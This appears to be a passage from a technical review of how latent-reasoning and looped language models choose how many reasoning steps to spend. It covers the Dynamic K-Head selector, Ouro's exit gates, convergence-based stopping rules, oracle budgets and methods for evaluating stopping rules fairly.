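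Lu and colleagues then tracked the intermediate result and the final answer across 16 loops on problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model calculated step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent before the answer, 7. In both readouts the two numbers rose together and the answer usually ranked higher, except around loop 6, where the intermediate result ranked higher in most examples. This is some evidence against step-by-step calculation across loops, but it comes from 67 easy questions that the model answered correctly. Each loop has four layers, so the model could also do both operations within one or two loops, and a single reading per loop might miss their order. Lu and colleagues leave activation patching to future work.

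### Choosing a budget before reasoning starts

If questions need different numbers of steps, a model could save time by choosing a budget for each one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic K-Head*, built such a selector for CODI. (They are not the Li and colleagues who ran the overwrite tests.)

They first took a CODI model on Llama-3.2-1B, trained with six latent steps, and ran it on GSM8K with every budget from 0 to 12. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the budget. Six steps solved 690 of the 1,319 questions and missed 629, which divide as follows:

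| Questions missed with six steps | Number |
|---|---|
| Solved only by some smaller budget | 125 |
| Solved only by some larger budget | 17 |
| Solved by both a smaller and a larger budget | 13 |
| Never solved | 474 |

There are six smaller budgets and six larger ones, so the number of attempts doesn't explain why smaller budgets recover more. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that later steps can overwrite a useful partial solution. But they found that a model with few latent steps may continue reasoning in words. In one example, a GPT-2 version of their model took a single latent step, wrote three equations and gave the correct answer. If the budget sweep also allowed this, some of the 125 recoveries may have come from written reasoning. Forcing the model to answer immediately would rule that out.

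The selector, called the K-head, is one linear layer. It takes as input the model's representation of the question before the first latent step and assigns a probability to each budget in {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8}. The model then uses the most probable budget.

Nobody tells the K-head which budget is correct. A DeepSeek model reads each training question, without its solution, and rates its difficulty from 1 (nearly one-step arithmetic) to 5 (unusually tricky). Training then works like this:

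1. For the first tenth of training, every question gets six steps.
2. After that, the model samples a budget for each question from the K-head's probabilities, mixed with some random choice.
3. For each question i, the method averages one learned vector e_k per budget, weighted by the K-head's probabilities: u_i = Σ_k p(k | q_i) e_k.
4. Within each batch, the two questions closest to i in difficulty form the set P_i, and P_i together with the eight furthest forms A_i. An extra loss pulls u_i towards the vectors in P_i and away from the other eight:

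L_i = −(1/|P_i|) Σ_{j∈P_i} ln [ exp(sim(u_i, u_j)/c) / Σ_{a∈A_i} exp(sim(u_i, u_a)/c) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity and c is a constant. The loss rewards similar budgets for similarly difficult questions, but doesn't require harder questions to get more steps.

The total number of tokens used on a question is the sum of the latent steps, the special markers, and every text token the model writes afterwards. In the example with one latent step, the total is 1 + 2 + 28 = 31 tokens, so counting only latent steps would badly understate it.

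| Model on GSM8K | Accuracy | Average cost in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct answer | 27.8% | 6.2 |
| Llama, CODI with six steps | 52.3% | 15.2 |
| Llama, Dynamic K-Head | 54.4% | 12.0 |
| Llama, written reasoning | 62.3% | 34.0 |
| GPT-2, CODI with six steps | 39.8% | 14.2 |
| GPT-2, Dynamic K-Head | 37.7% | 11.6 |

On Llama, the method cuts computation by 21% and raises accuracy by 2.1 points, or 28 questions. On GPT-2, it cuts computation by 19% and lowers accuracy by 2.1 points. The reduction in computation looks more reliable than the gain in accuracy, which is small for a comparison between separately trained models. When Li, Chen and colleagues changed only the weight of the difficulty loss, accuracy on Llama ranged from 49.1% to 54.5%.

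In one of those variants, which used a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.03, the K-head picked almost the same budget for every question. The model still scored 52.6%, slightly above six-step CODI, using only 10.3 tokens. Much of the reduction in tokens may therefore come from training with varied budgets and then using a short one, rather than from choosing a budget for each question. To check this, one could train a model on the same mixture of budgets and test it with each fixed budget.

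### Deciding during the run

An *exit gate* makes the decision while the model is reasoning. After each loop t, Ouro's gate turns the state into a probability λ_t of stopping there, given that the model has not stopped yet. The probability of having stopped by loop t is

F(t) = 1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_t),

and F is 1 at the last loop. The model exits at the first loop where F reaches a threshold q. If λ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, F is 0.20, 0.60, 0.84 and 1. A threshold of 0.5 stops the model after loop 2, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it run all four.

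In a second training stage, Zhu, Wang and colleagues freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue when one more loop lowers the prediction error by more than a small amount. This training label reflects the gain from only one loop, so the gate may learn to stop at a loop that changes little, even if the next one would have corrected the answer.

A *convergence rule* needs no training. Geiping and colleagues stop Huginn when the KL divergence between the predictions of two successive loops falls below 0.0005. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, this lowered the score only from 5.63 to 5.56. Ouro's version stops when the state moves less than a set distance between loops. A convergence rule has to compare two loops before it can stop, and it can stop too early if the prediction or state barely changes for one loop but would change more in later ones.

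Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that their trained gate did best on MMLU, and that the convergence rule came within 1 to 2 points of it at moderate budgets. But *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) later found that in several settings, stopping when the model's confidence was high worked at least as well as a learned gate.

Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, compared Ouro's gate with a trained probe that predicts whether the answer has reached its stable match. Which one saved more loops depended on how he set the thresholds. When he allowed any threshold that lost at most 1 point of accuracy on development questions, the gate saved more. When he also required the upper end of the estimated loss to stay within 1 point, the probe saved about a fifth of a loop more per question (5.3% of the four-loop budget). Under this stricter rule, the probe was not shown to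 beat an untrained KL rule.

These methods also have more information than a selector that sets the budget in advance. In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), a gate trained to predict Ouro's exit before the loops began performed poorly, while a gate that predicted the exit one loop ahead closely matched the original. Dynamic K-Head may avoid part of this problem because the model trains together with its selector.

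### Why the best budget in hindsight is out of reach

After a sweep, someone with the answer key can pick the best budget for each question. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines this *oracle* budget for written reasoning as the smallest tested budget that gives the correct answer, which is the same as the first hit. In the Dynamic K-Head sweep, an oracle would solve 845 questions (64.1%), compared with 62.3% for Llama with written reasoning.

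No stopping rule is guaranteed to reach this figure, because the oracle uses the correct answer, which the model isn't given. Suppose two questions produce the same early answers, 24, 13, 28 and 28, with the same confidence at each step. The correct answer is 13 for the first question and 28 for the second, so the oracle stops after the second answer on the first question and after the third answer on the second. A rule that uses only these answers and confidences has to stop at the same point on both, so it gets at least one wrong. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) proves a similar result for planning systems, using pairs of cases whose progress looks identical but whose best stopping points differ. A selector that also uses the hidden states may do better, but to match the oracle it would have to identify a correct answer whenever one appeared.

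The stable match is a more realistic target. Finding it takes a full run but no answer key, so an evaluator can label any number of questions and train a rule to predict it. A perfect rule would keep the full-budget accuracy with the fewest steps, but it could never exceed that accuracy, which for six-step CODI is 690 questions answered correctly.

### Testing a stopping rule fairly

The evaluator should set every threshold on development questions, then test the rule once on questions not used to set them, including some from another data set. For example, Pagadala tuned his probe to lose at most 1 point, but it lost 3.3 on Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations that he had not used for development. The probe stopped early on most of those questions. Ouro's own gate stayed within the 1-point limit.

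A stopping rule also has to beat a fixed budget with the same average number of loops. If the rule averages 2.5 loops, the evaluator can compare it with running a random half of the questions for two loops and the other half for three. On MMLU, Ouro scores 60.4% with two loops and 66.7% with three, so this random split would score about 63.6%. The trained gate reaches about 66% at the same average, a gain of roughly 2.4 points. Before its second stage of training, the gate reached about 64%, hardly better than the random split.

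Accuracy alone can hide how often a rule stops too soon, just as it can hide answers that flip after an overwrite. The evaluator should therefore let every stopped run continue to the full budget and count the answers that change. Changes from wrong to right matter most if the rule will later be used on harder questions, because more of those questions may need the later steps.

Compute measurements should count the loops the computer actually runs. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained looped models with a gate and a maximum of eight loops. They compared the average number of loops the gate predicted with the number actually run for each token and for a batch of 32 texts, which has to wait for its slowest token.

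| Training of the 370M model | Predicted | Run per token | Run per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores a weighted average of all loops | 3.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Scores every loop separately | 4.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The second model predicted text better than a model with no gate, by 0.022 bits per byte when both used the same number of loops per token, but by only 0.001 when both used the same number per batch. Pagadala points out that Ouro's released code saves no computation, because it runs all four loops for every token before choosing which one to read.
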